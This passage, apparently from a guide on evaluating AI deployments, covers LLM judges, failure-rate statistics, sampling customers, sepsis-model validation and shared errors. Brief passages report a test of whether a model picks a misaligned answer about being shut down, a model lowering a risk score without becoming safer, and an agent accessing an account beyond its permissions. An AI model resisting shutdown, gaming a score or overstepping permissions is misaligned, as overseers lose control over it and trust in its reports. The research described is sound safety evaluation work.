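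The instructions to a judge need careful wording, because a "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports everything in the answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. An answer with an invented side effect would fail under the first definition but could pass under the second. Average scores can also hide serious errors. In the foundation's example, a colonoscopy summary gets nearly everything right but misstates the number of polyps, which may make it useless to a doctor.

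To check a model judge, the evaluator can have one of the clinic's doctors score the same answers without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should contain plenty of answers that are known to be bad. If only two answers in a hundred are unsafe, a judge that passes everything will agree with the doctor 98% of the time without catching either unsafe answer. The important measures are the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and the share of safe answers it wrongly fails. Leigh Bates of PwC warns in the pilot's report that a judge from the same family as the tested model may be biased, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

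Experts were needed throughout the pilot. Besides scoring, they helped choose the risks and measures, marked the correct answers, checked the automated judges and interpreted the results. The foundation says organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time this takes. The clinic would be sensible to book a doctor's time before anyone writes a test case.

Even a careful judge can miss a danger if it has no information about the user. The usual dose of ibuprofen is safe for most adults but can harm someone with kidney disease. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much such information changes a safety rating. The researchers put health and money questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields had invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on things like income,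 illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated each answer on a seven-point scale, once without a profile and once with it.

When rated without a user profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". When rated with the profile of a highly vulnerable person, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly. An average over all users could therefore look safe while highly vulnerable users received unsafe advice.

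Adding some personal details to the test questions, as real users often do, may not be enough. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts, the ratings of the models' answers to highly vulnerable people rose to nearly 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. The results did not differ significantly between the facts users said they would mention and those professionals considered most relevant, partly because the two lists were so similar.

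The size of the drop is uncertain because no human experts checked the AI judge, and a judge that reads about someone's debts and illnesses may become more cautious even if the advice is no worse. The drop did occur for all three models and both subjects. At the clinic, the evaluator could write a few patient profiles with a doctor, give them to the judge, and report the results for vulnerable patients separately. The assistant should get only what a real patient would have told it.

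### Running the test and reading the failures

Goh and colleagues recommend treating the application as a black box, which means sending questions in and looking only at the output. The result reflects what a user would experience, and the same test works on applications with very different designs. For the clinic, the output is the text message on the patient's phone. If the evaluator scored the model's full answer instead, a warning cut off by the 300-character limit would count as delivered.

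A black-box test can show that an answer is wrong without showing why. One of the pilot's cases, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, shows how a tester can find the cause. The hospital's application extracted key facts from patients' medical reports and recommended a schedule of follow-up checks based on established guidelines. The hospital worried most about wrong facts and wrong recommendations for individual patients. It had historical records to test with, but experts had to mark up some again before an automated test could use them.

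The testing firm, SoftServe, first compared the facts and recommendation in the final output with those a medical expert considered correct. A language model could score the quality of the summary. SoftServe then added two checks inside the application, both of which ran as ordinary code without an AI judge. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list. The other put the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a recommendation.

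Suppose the application recommends a check in five years when the patient needs one in three. If the model misread the number of polyps, the fault is in the extraction. If it read the report correctly and the decision tree gives three years for those facts, the fault is in a later step. The checks can also reveal that the model misread a fact even though the recommendation was correct, an error that didn't matter for this patient but could for another.

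The clinic's evaluator can do much the same by saving the passages that the search software returns for each question. A wrong dose may come from an outdated leaflet, in which case the clinic needs to fix its archive, or from a misreading of the right leaflet. Four of the pilot's 17 pairs reported that they couldn't trace in enough detail what happened inside the application, so it is worth asking for these records before the test starts.

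Checking the steps a system takes matters more for agents, since an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. In October 2026, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published a starter kit for testing agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, it covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. At the bank, a test that checked only the customer's final balance would miss an agent that had accessed another customer's account.

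The evaluator still has to interpret the failure rate. Goh and colleagues point out that a poor score doesn't always make an application unsafe to launch, because a login requirement, for instance, may keep most attackers away. Since one wrong dose may matter more than twenty clumsy refusals, someone with medical knowledge should read every failure and a sample of the passes, then group the failures by cause. After a fix, the evaluator needs new test cases as well as the old ones, because the clinic may have repaired only the examples it was shown.

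### What a clean run supports

If the clinic's assistant answers every test question safely, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 299 tests in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. With 298 tests, it is just over 5%. So it takes at least 299 independent tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

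The 95% confidence limit means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. After n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so 100 clean tests support a rate below about 3%. A single failure in 299 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These numbers are easy to get wrong. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes in the pilot's report that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The same formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%.

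The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and near-duplicates are not. Suppose the 299 tests are 23 questions, each in 13 wordings. If the assistant knows the answer to a question, it will probably pass all 13 versions, and if it doesn't, it will probably fail most of them. In the extreme case where the versions always pass or fail together, the evaluator has only 23 independent tests. A clean run would then support the claim that the failure rate is below about 12%, not 1%.

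Most near-duplicates fall in between. A common approximation is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 13 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 299 tests count as about 43 independent ones, and the limit is about 7%. A clean run gives no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. Unless earlier tests provide an estimate, the cautious choice is to count only the original questions.

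GovTech Singapore's test had 1,600 basic prompts. Goh and colleagues also used attack templates to make 21 variants of each, or 33,600 in total. They had good reason to add these, since they wanted to see how more elaborate attacks affected the score. But if the system passed all 33,600, an evaluator who treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below about 0.009%. Counting only the 1,600 basic prompts would raise that limit to about 0.19%.

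An imperfect judge also weakens the result. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe answers, 299 apparent passes support a true failure rate below 1.25%, because the 1% limit covers only the failures it would catch. The test questions must also resemble the questions the clinic really gets. A clean run on 299 hostile prompts gives no limit on wrong doses in ordinary conversations, so attacks and ordinary questions need separate tests.

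Even if all these conditions hold, a limit of 1% may be too high for the clinic. If patients ask 1,000 questions a week, the result is compatible with nearly ten unsafe answers a week. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent questions, far more than most of the pilot's testers used. If the evaluator tested many deployments, the calculation would also need a correction, because some could pass by luck. For the most serious harms, it may be more practical to stop the model from answering at all, for example by having the assistant copy doses directly from the current leaflet.

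## Choosing which deployments to test and estimating the rest

In Singapore's pilot, many teams spent 50 to 100 hours testing a single application. At that pace, testing the invented service's 200 deployments would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, and some customers would change their configurations before the evaluator finished. In practice, the evaluator will test a sample of deployments and estimate results for the rest. The quality of those estimates depends heavily on how the evaluator picks the sample.

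### How much 20 clean results show

Suppose the evaluator draws 20 of the 200 customers at random, tests their deployments and finds that all 20 pass. (What counts as passing is a separate decision.) That may sound like good evidence about the other 180. But if 26 of the 200 deployments would fail, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of them is

174/200 × 173/199 × … × 155/181 ≈ 5.3%

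With 27 failing deployments, the chance of 20 clean results drops to 4.7%. So at 95% confidence, 20 clean results are still consistent with up to 26 failures, or 13% of the customers, all among the 180 untested deployments.

Forty clean results would lower the limit to 12, and a hundred would lower it to 4. One failure among the 20 would raise it to 41.

### Ways to draw the sample

The calculation is valid only if the 20 deployments are chosen at random. If the provider chooses them, it may pick customers it knows well, who probably test their products more carefully than most. Even if all 20 passed, the result would then put no upper limit on how many of the others could fail.

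But a random sample can easily miss a small group. If five of the 200 customers are clinics, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains no clinics. The evaluator can prevent this by sorting the customers by type of use and drawing at random within each type. The types should reflect both the industry and whatever affects safety, such as access to tools or a private archive of documents. Differences that nobody thought to sort by will stay hidden. If the evaluator tests one of the five clinics, and the only clinic with an archive of old leaflets is one of the other four, the test won't reveal what the archive does.

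When some types get more than their share of tests, the evaluator has to weight the results. Suppose it tests all five clinics and 15 of the other 195 customers, and two clinics and one other customer fail. Each of the 15 represents 13 customers, so the estimate is 2 + 13 = 15 failing deployments. Applying the unweighted failure rate of 3 in 20 to all 200 customers would give 30. The estimate of 15 is still very uncertain, because most of it comes from one failure.

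Sampling by traffic gives a customer with ten times the requests ten times the chance of selection. This suits an estimate of the pooled failure rate, which is total failures divided by total requests across all customers. If 20 of 200 customers send 90% of the requests, testing those 20 covers most of the traffic but misses the other 180 customers. A small recruiter whose product rejects every applicant with a foreign degree would barely change the pooled rate, though it would be very unfair to those applicants.

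The evaluator could also start with the deployments that could do the most harm, such as the clinic and the bank, whose assistant can access customers' accounts. It would then have to guess where the serious harms are, and the results wouldn't carry over to the other deployments, which might be safer because their tasks are simpler, or less safe because their owners saw no need for care.

An evaluator of the invented service could reasonably test every deployment that could seriously injure someone or empty a bank account, plus a random sample of the rest from each type. Sampling at least two from each type lets the evaluator see how much similar deployments differ. If someone needs the pooled rate, the evaluator can weight the results by traffic afterwards.

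Auditors face a similar problem when a company with hundreds of branches wants a single certificate for its management system. Under the rule given by the accreditation body IAS (2021), the first audit must visit at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, so at least 15 of 200. The rules also call for random sampling of 25%, according to European Accreditation's *Question 46.5 IAF MD1, Sampling size*. Auditors choose sites based on factors such as recent changes and differences in language and regulation.

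Even if the 15 sites were chosen at random and all passed, up to 34 of the 200 could still fail. Such a small sample is easier to defend for a company than for an AI service, because the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) applies to organisations whose sites share a single management system, and the auditor also inspects the central office that runs it. The provider's 200 customers have no central office, so copying the square-root rule would be a mistake.

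The evaluator should also decide what counts as one deployment before drawing the sample. European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* describes a certifier that merged several small sites into "one site" before working out how many to visit, which made the sample smaller. An evaluator could shrink the sample in a similar way by accident if a customer runs three products through one account and the evaluator counts them as one deployment.

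### One sepsis model in four health systems

American hospitals provide an unusually well-documented case of one company's model running at many customers. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic released version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

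*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model at four health systems just after each had switched it on. The study covered 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays), of which 7,401 met the criteria for sepsis. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met those criteria.

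Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

A hospital also needs a threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that alerts caught 60% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 60%).

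| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis rate after exclusions | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

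The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

The last column counts each encounter once and gives the share of flagged encounters in which the patient developed sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but this share was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was about three and a half times as common at Oregon. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would wrongly expect MetroHealth to have the higher share, which matters a great deal to nurses. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

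Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation. The model is probably better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. More than 60% of cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at Oregon. The Michigan and Oregon data also came from large specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

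Laboratory routines also affect the results. Without a blood count, the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a result was available. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

Large differences remained even though all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. The study can't show how the model performs without this fine-tuning. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Since an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, the model may look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this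 kind less likely.

### Epic's own figures

A hospital choosing a model will often have only the vendor's results. For version 2, Epic reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Of the four sites Wong and colleagues report, only Oregon, at 0.85, falls inside that range. Michigan was slightly below it and the other two were well above, though Wong and colleagues call their results consistent with Epic's. Epic's figures gave a fair or even low estimate of average accuracy but were a poor guide to how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

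Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, which was too optimistic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with results from 11 sites. The AUROCs ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range, with a pooled value of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUROCs as low as 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

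One possible reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model may partly have been predicting what the doctor knew. At the four sites that tested version 2, version 1 also ran silently and reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site.

### What four sites suggest about a fifth

Two hospitals can get different results from the same model because of chance or because the model works better at one of them. Chance matters less as the number of patients grows. At Michigan, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.005. The standard deviation of the four sites' AUROCs is 0.046, about nine times as large, so nearly all of the variation between the sites reflects real differences. Testing the model on ten times as many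 patients at Michigan would make that hospital's figure more precise but would hardly help predict the result at another hospital.

Patel and colleagues measured the same thing for version 1 and found an I² of 99.7%. I² is a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences. With hundreds of thousands of patients, it can be close to 100% even when those differences are too small to matter, so the spread itself needs to be checked. A spread from 0.54 to 0.72 is large, since 0.54 is barely better than a coin toss.

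A prediction interval gives a range for the next site by combining the spread between sites with the uncertainty about their average. If k sites have mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that grows as the number of sites shrinks. For the four AUROCs, m is 0.8725, s is 0.0457 and t is 3.18, so the interval is 0.8725 ± 0.163. That runs from about 0.71 to 1.04, and since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the result is 0.71 to the ceiling of 1. A fifth hospital might get an excellent model or a mediocre one.

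The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, at 0.80 to 0.95. It is useful for estimating the model's overall value, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction about the next site. The manager of an untested hospital needs the wider prediction interval.

Even the wider interval is rough. The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, which can't be quite right if the interval goes above 1. Repeating the calculation on the log-odds scale, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1, gives 0.62 to 0.97. With so few sites, the choice of scale can move the lower end by nearly a tenth.

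The formula also assumes the sites were drawn at random, but these were four health systems with researchers able to run a validation. Hospitals without such staff may maintain their data less carefully or skip the fine-tuning. For the older model, the same formula applied to the 11 sites in Patel and colleagues' review predicts an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.79 at the next site, yet one of the four sites in the later study had an AUROC of 0.84. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, but the 11 sites were also a narrow group, since nine came from one study and the other two results were both from Michigan.

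Testing more sites would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. It extends about 3.6 standard deviations either side of the mean with four sites and about 2.1 with 20. More sites can't shrink it much below 2, because hospitals really do differ. Learning more about a particular hospital requires testing the model there, as both groups of researchers recommend.

The same reasoning helps an evaluator choose between testing more deployments and asking more questions at each. Suppose the invented service's deployments give unsafe answers to 5% of test questions on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between deployments. Asking 300 questions at each of 20 deployments would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Asking the same 6,000 questions across 60 deployments, 100 at each, would reduce the standard error to below 0.5 points. But at 50 to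 100 hours each, the additional 40 deployments would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. If the evaluator wants to know whether the clinic's assistant is safe, they should ask more questions at the clinic.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they happen once in a million requests, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. If 20 deployments each pass 300 independent tests, the 6,000 clean results suggest that the pooled failure rate for those deployments is below about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a service handling a million requests a day would have about 500 failures a day.

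In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test question by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't show that the next will be safe. Two questions that each got a safe answer might have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred.

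As the number of questions grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to grow too. To forecast how fast, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), so that a higher score means greater risk. They then assumed that, among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share S of questions scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

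They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. One question in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for n questions is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

As an example with only two points, suppose that among 1,000 test questions, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the single riskiest has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Between the riskiest 1 in 100 questions and the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks from −4 to −3, which is three quarters of its size. On the straight line, it shrinks by the same ratio with every further factor of ten, first to −2.25 and then to about −1.69. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 questions is therefore 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%. If a user sent that question 50 times, the behaviour would appear about once.

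The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type of tail, one of three the theory allows. They give reasons to expect this type but do not prove that language models must follow it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely four of Anthropic's models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. They used a small set of requests to forecast the highest probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the real value. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value.

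Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but an evaluator can't rely on any single forecast. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of just the riskiest.

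Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is close to forecasting across customers. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions under each prompt. One kind of question asked whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down. They forecast how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst prompt, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

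The method would be hard to apply to a sample of 20 deployments, because the ten highest scores would be half the sample rather than a tail. The provider doesn't need such a forecast for customers on the direct route, because it can ask the model the same questions under every one of their system prompts.

### Where the forecast fails

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the requests in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two populations differ, but they note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. The line must also stay straight well beyond the last test result, and the sample must contain the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest.

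Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users. They measured risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts.

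This is more worrying because the method inherently tends to forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, even if the line is perfectly straight, a hundredfold forecast is on average as high as the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many uses as the forecast covers. That may explain why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. On the real prompts, something more than offset this upward bias.

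Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Their paper also gives a formula for a rare mode, a kind of high-risk input that the test set happens to lack. Suppose the invented service's document reader returns a blank page when someone uploads a photograph of handwriting, and the model then makes up what the document says. Ordinary typed documents give no hint of this, so no line drawn through their scores will predict it. If such uploads make up a share ε of all requests, the chance that none appears in m tests but at least one appears in N uses is

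(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

The first factor is the chance that testing misses the problem, and the second is the chance that it occurs in use. If ε is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 tests miss the problem with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over a million uses, it is practically certain to occur, and about 100 users will experience it. So there is about a 90% chance that testing misses the problem and it then occurs in use. It takes about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%.

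### Getting enough cases

Few evaluators could write 30,000 realistic tests, but the provider may already have far more requests than that in its records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records. Before releasing a new model, the company takes contexts from past conversations, has the new model respond, and counts how often the responses contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, it can check the estimate by making the same measurement on real traffic. OpenAI uses the method alongside targeted tests and red teaming, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

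The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see the real usage data, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it appears to work. AlgeriaTech News reports that estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by about 10, and that the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

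The invented service's provider could do the same with its customers' past requests, if their contracts allow it. This would give a good estimate of the pooled failure rate but a weaker one for each customer. At 1,000 questions a week, the clinic produces only 52,000 in a year. If the new model answered all of them safely, the result would support a failure rate below about 1 in 17,000 for the clinic. Williams reports that public collections of conversations can also give useful estimates, which would help evaluators who have no access to private records. These collections probably contain few payslips or CVs, so they would be less useful for the bank and the recruiter.

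For rarer failures, the evaluator can test risky cases more often than they occur, then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose 1% of the bank's requests involve paying a new recipient. If the evaluator tests 1,000 such requests and five fail, the failure rate for these requests is 0.5%, which adds 0.5% × 1%, or 1 in 20,000, to the bank's overall failure rate. Testing 1,000 ordinary requests instead would have given the evaluator only about a 5% chance of seeing even one of these failures.

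Researchers are refining this idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model to estimate the probability of a harmful answer in a given context with far fewer samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that make a model consume excessive resources and estimates how likely such behaviour is under a fixed distribution of prompts. The estimate matters because a search alone gives no probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out. For example, if a red team finds one request that empties an account, the bank still doesn't know how often to expect it.

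Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing severe failures can itself be dangerous, so the bank should use test accounts that hold no real money. The simple method also requires the evaluator to know which requests are risky, so it doesn't help with the handwriting problem if nobody has thought of handwriting as a risk.

A request that is rare across the whole service may be common at one customer. Suppose all the handwritten uploads go to a small recruiter that sends 0.1% of the traffic, and one in ten of its requests is handwritten. If the evaluator draws 1,000 tests in proportion to traffic, about one will come from this recruiter, and the chance of testing no handwritten uploads is about 90%. Giving each of the 200 customers five tests uses the same 1,000 tests and reduces that chance to 59%. Thirty tests at the recruiter alone would reduce it to 4%. It is therefore worth asking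 each customer what is unusual about its requests before writing more tests.

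## Measuring errors that repeat across customers

Separate tests can't show whether deployments fail the same people, and this matters more as the number of customers grows. Suppose five employers screen applicants through the invented service, and each wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. A suitable person who applies to all five can expect 5 × 10% = 0.5 wrong rejections on average, whatever the pattern of errors. But the pattern makes a large difference to what happens to 100,000 such people:

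| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if the employers share every error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |

If the errors are shared, all five employers reject 1 in 10 suitable people, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent. But shared errors also leave more suitable people with no wrong rejections (90% compared with 59%), so they aren't worse for everyone. They are worse overall if the fifth rejection does more harm than the first, which it usually does when it removes someone's last chance of a job.

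This can happen even when the employers share only some of their errors. Suppose the model misreads a CV layout that 1% of suitable applicants use, and the employers make their other mistakes independently. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, but the joint failure rate is now about 1%, or 1,000 times the rate for independent errors. Nearly all of the joint failures come from the misread layout.

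### Observed and expected failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect. They divide the share of people whom every deployment fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent. For k deployments with failure rates p₁ to pₖ, the ratio is

H = (share of people whom all k deployments fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

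A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as independence predicts, and a higher ratio means failures fall on the same people more often than independence predicts. For the five employers with fully shared errors, H is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected rate because inaccurate systems would have many joint failures even if their errors were independent. They also wanted the measure to draw attention to people who fail everywhere even when overall accuracy is high.

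The ratio can mislead if the evaluator reports it alone, because its maximum depends on the failure rates and the number of deployments. Two employers that each wrongly reject half of all suitable applicants can't have a ratio above 2, even if they reject exactly the same half. Two employers that each wrongly reject 0.1% could have a ratio of 100 when they both reject only 1 suitable applicant in 10,000. The evaluator should therefore report the joint failure rate next to the ratio.

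A high ratio can also occur without a shared component, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose half of the CVs are clear and no employer gets them wrong, while each employer independently rejects 20% of the other half by mistake. The average error rate is still 10%, but the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.016%, which gives a ratio of 16.

### Experiments with shared data and shared models

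Bommasani and colleagues first tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. One of their datasets came from a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. They trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained all three models on the same people's records, then compared the results with training each model on different people drawn at random from the survey. They ran this comparison on three datasets with four kinds of model.

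The models that learned from the same records generally had a higher ratio, with some exceptions. The two versions had almost identical error rates where the researchers compared them, so an accuracy test would not have distinguished them. On the Census data, the ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model gets wrong for reasons unrelated to their group.

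The results for shared models were mixed. In one experiment, the researchers built classifiers for two tasks, telling from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. They trained some classifiers from scratch, fine-tuned others from an existing image model called CLIP, and made a third kind by adding a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP, which is known as probing. They expected the classifiers trained from scratch to have the lowest ratio, since those shared no existing model. Instead, those had the highest, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they were trained on nothing else.

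They also adapted a language model, RoBERTa, to four collections of text, including film reviews and news articles. Probing again gave the highest ratio. Fine-tuning the whole model and fine-tuning less than 0.1% of it gave similar, lower ratios, so the number of unchanged parameters doesn't explain the difference. The collections had no people in common, so the researchers could compare only groups. They trained no language models from scratch, and therefore this experiment can't show whether sharing a model is worse than not sharing one.

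Most customers of the invented service write a system prompt and leave the model unchanged. This is closer to probing than to fine-tuning, so they may share more errors than customers who fine-tune. That is only a guess, because a prompt is not a classifier and the experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. The experiments also used tasks that differed from one another, while five employers that all judge CVs have more similar tasks. The experiments give an evaluator good reason to measure joint failure, but their results can't replace that measurement.

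### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Shared errors can also harm the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They show that firms can end up hiring worse people after switching to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the evaluators they had before.

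In the basic model, two firms each fill one job from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. In the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for each firm's own evaluator and 2.2 for the algorithm, the algorithm is slightly better. It puts A first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for an evaluator.

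If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so both miss A whenever the algorithm ranks A last. This happens 12.4% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm takes a fresh look at whoever remains. Both then miss A only if two separate evaluators make a mistake about A, which happens 11.6% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

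| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a hire quality of 1.239 instead of the 1.241 they would have had if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

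They prove that, for any accuracy of the firms' own evaluators, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice in that ranking. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm choosing second. The second condition is that this firm does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

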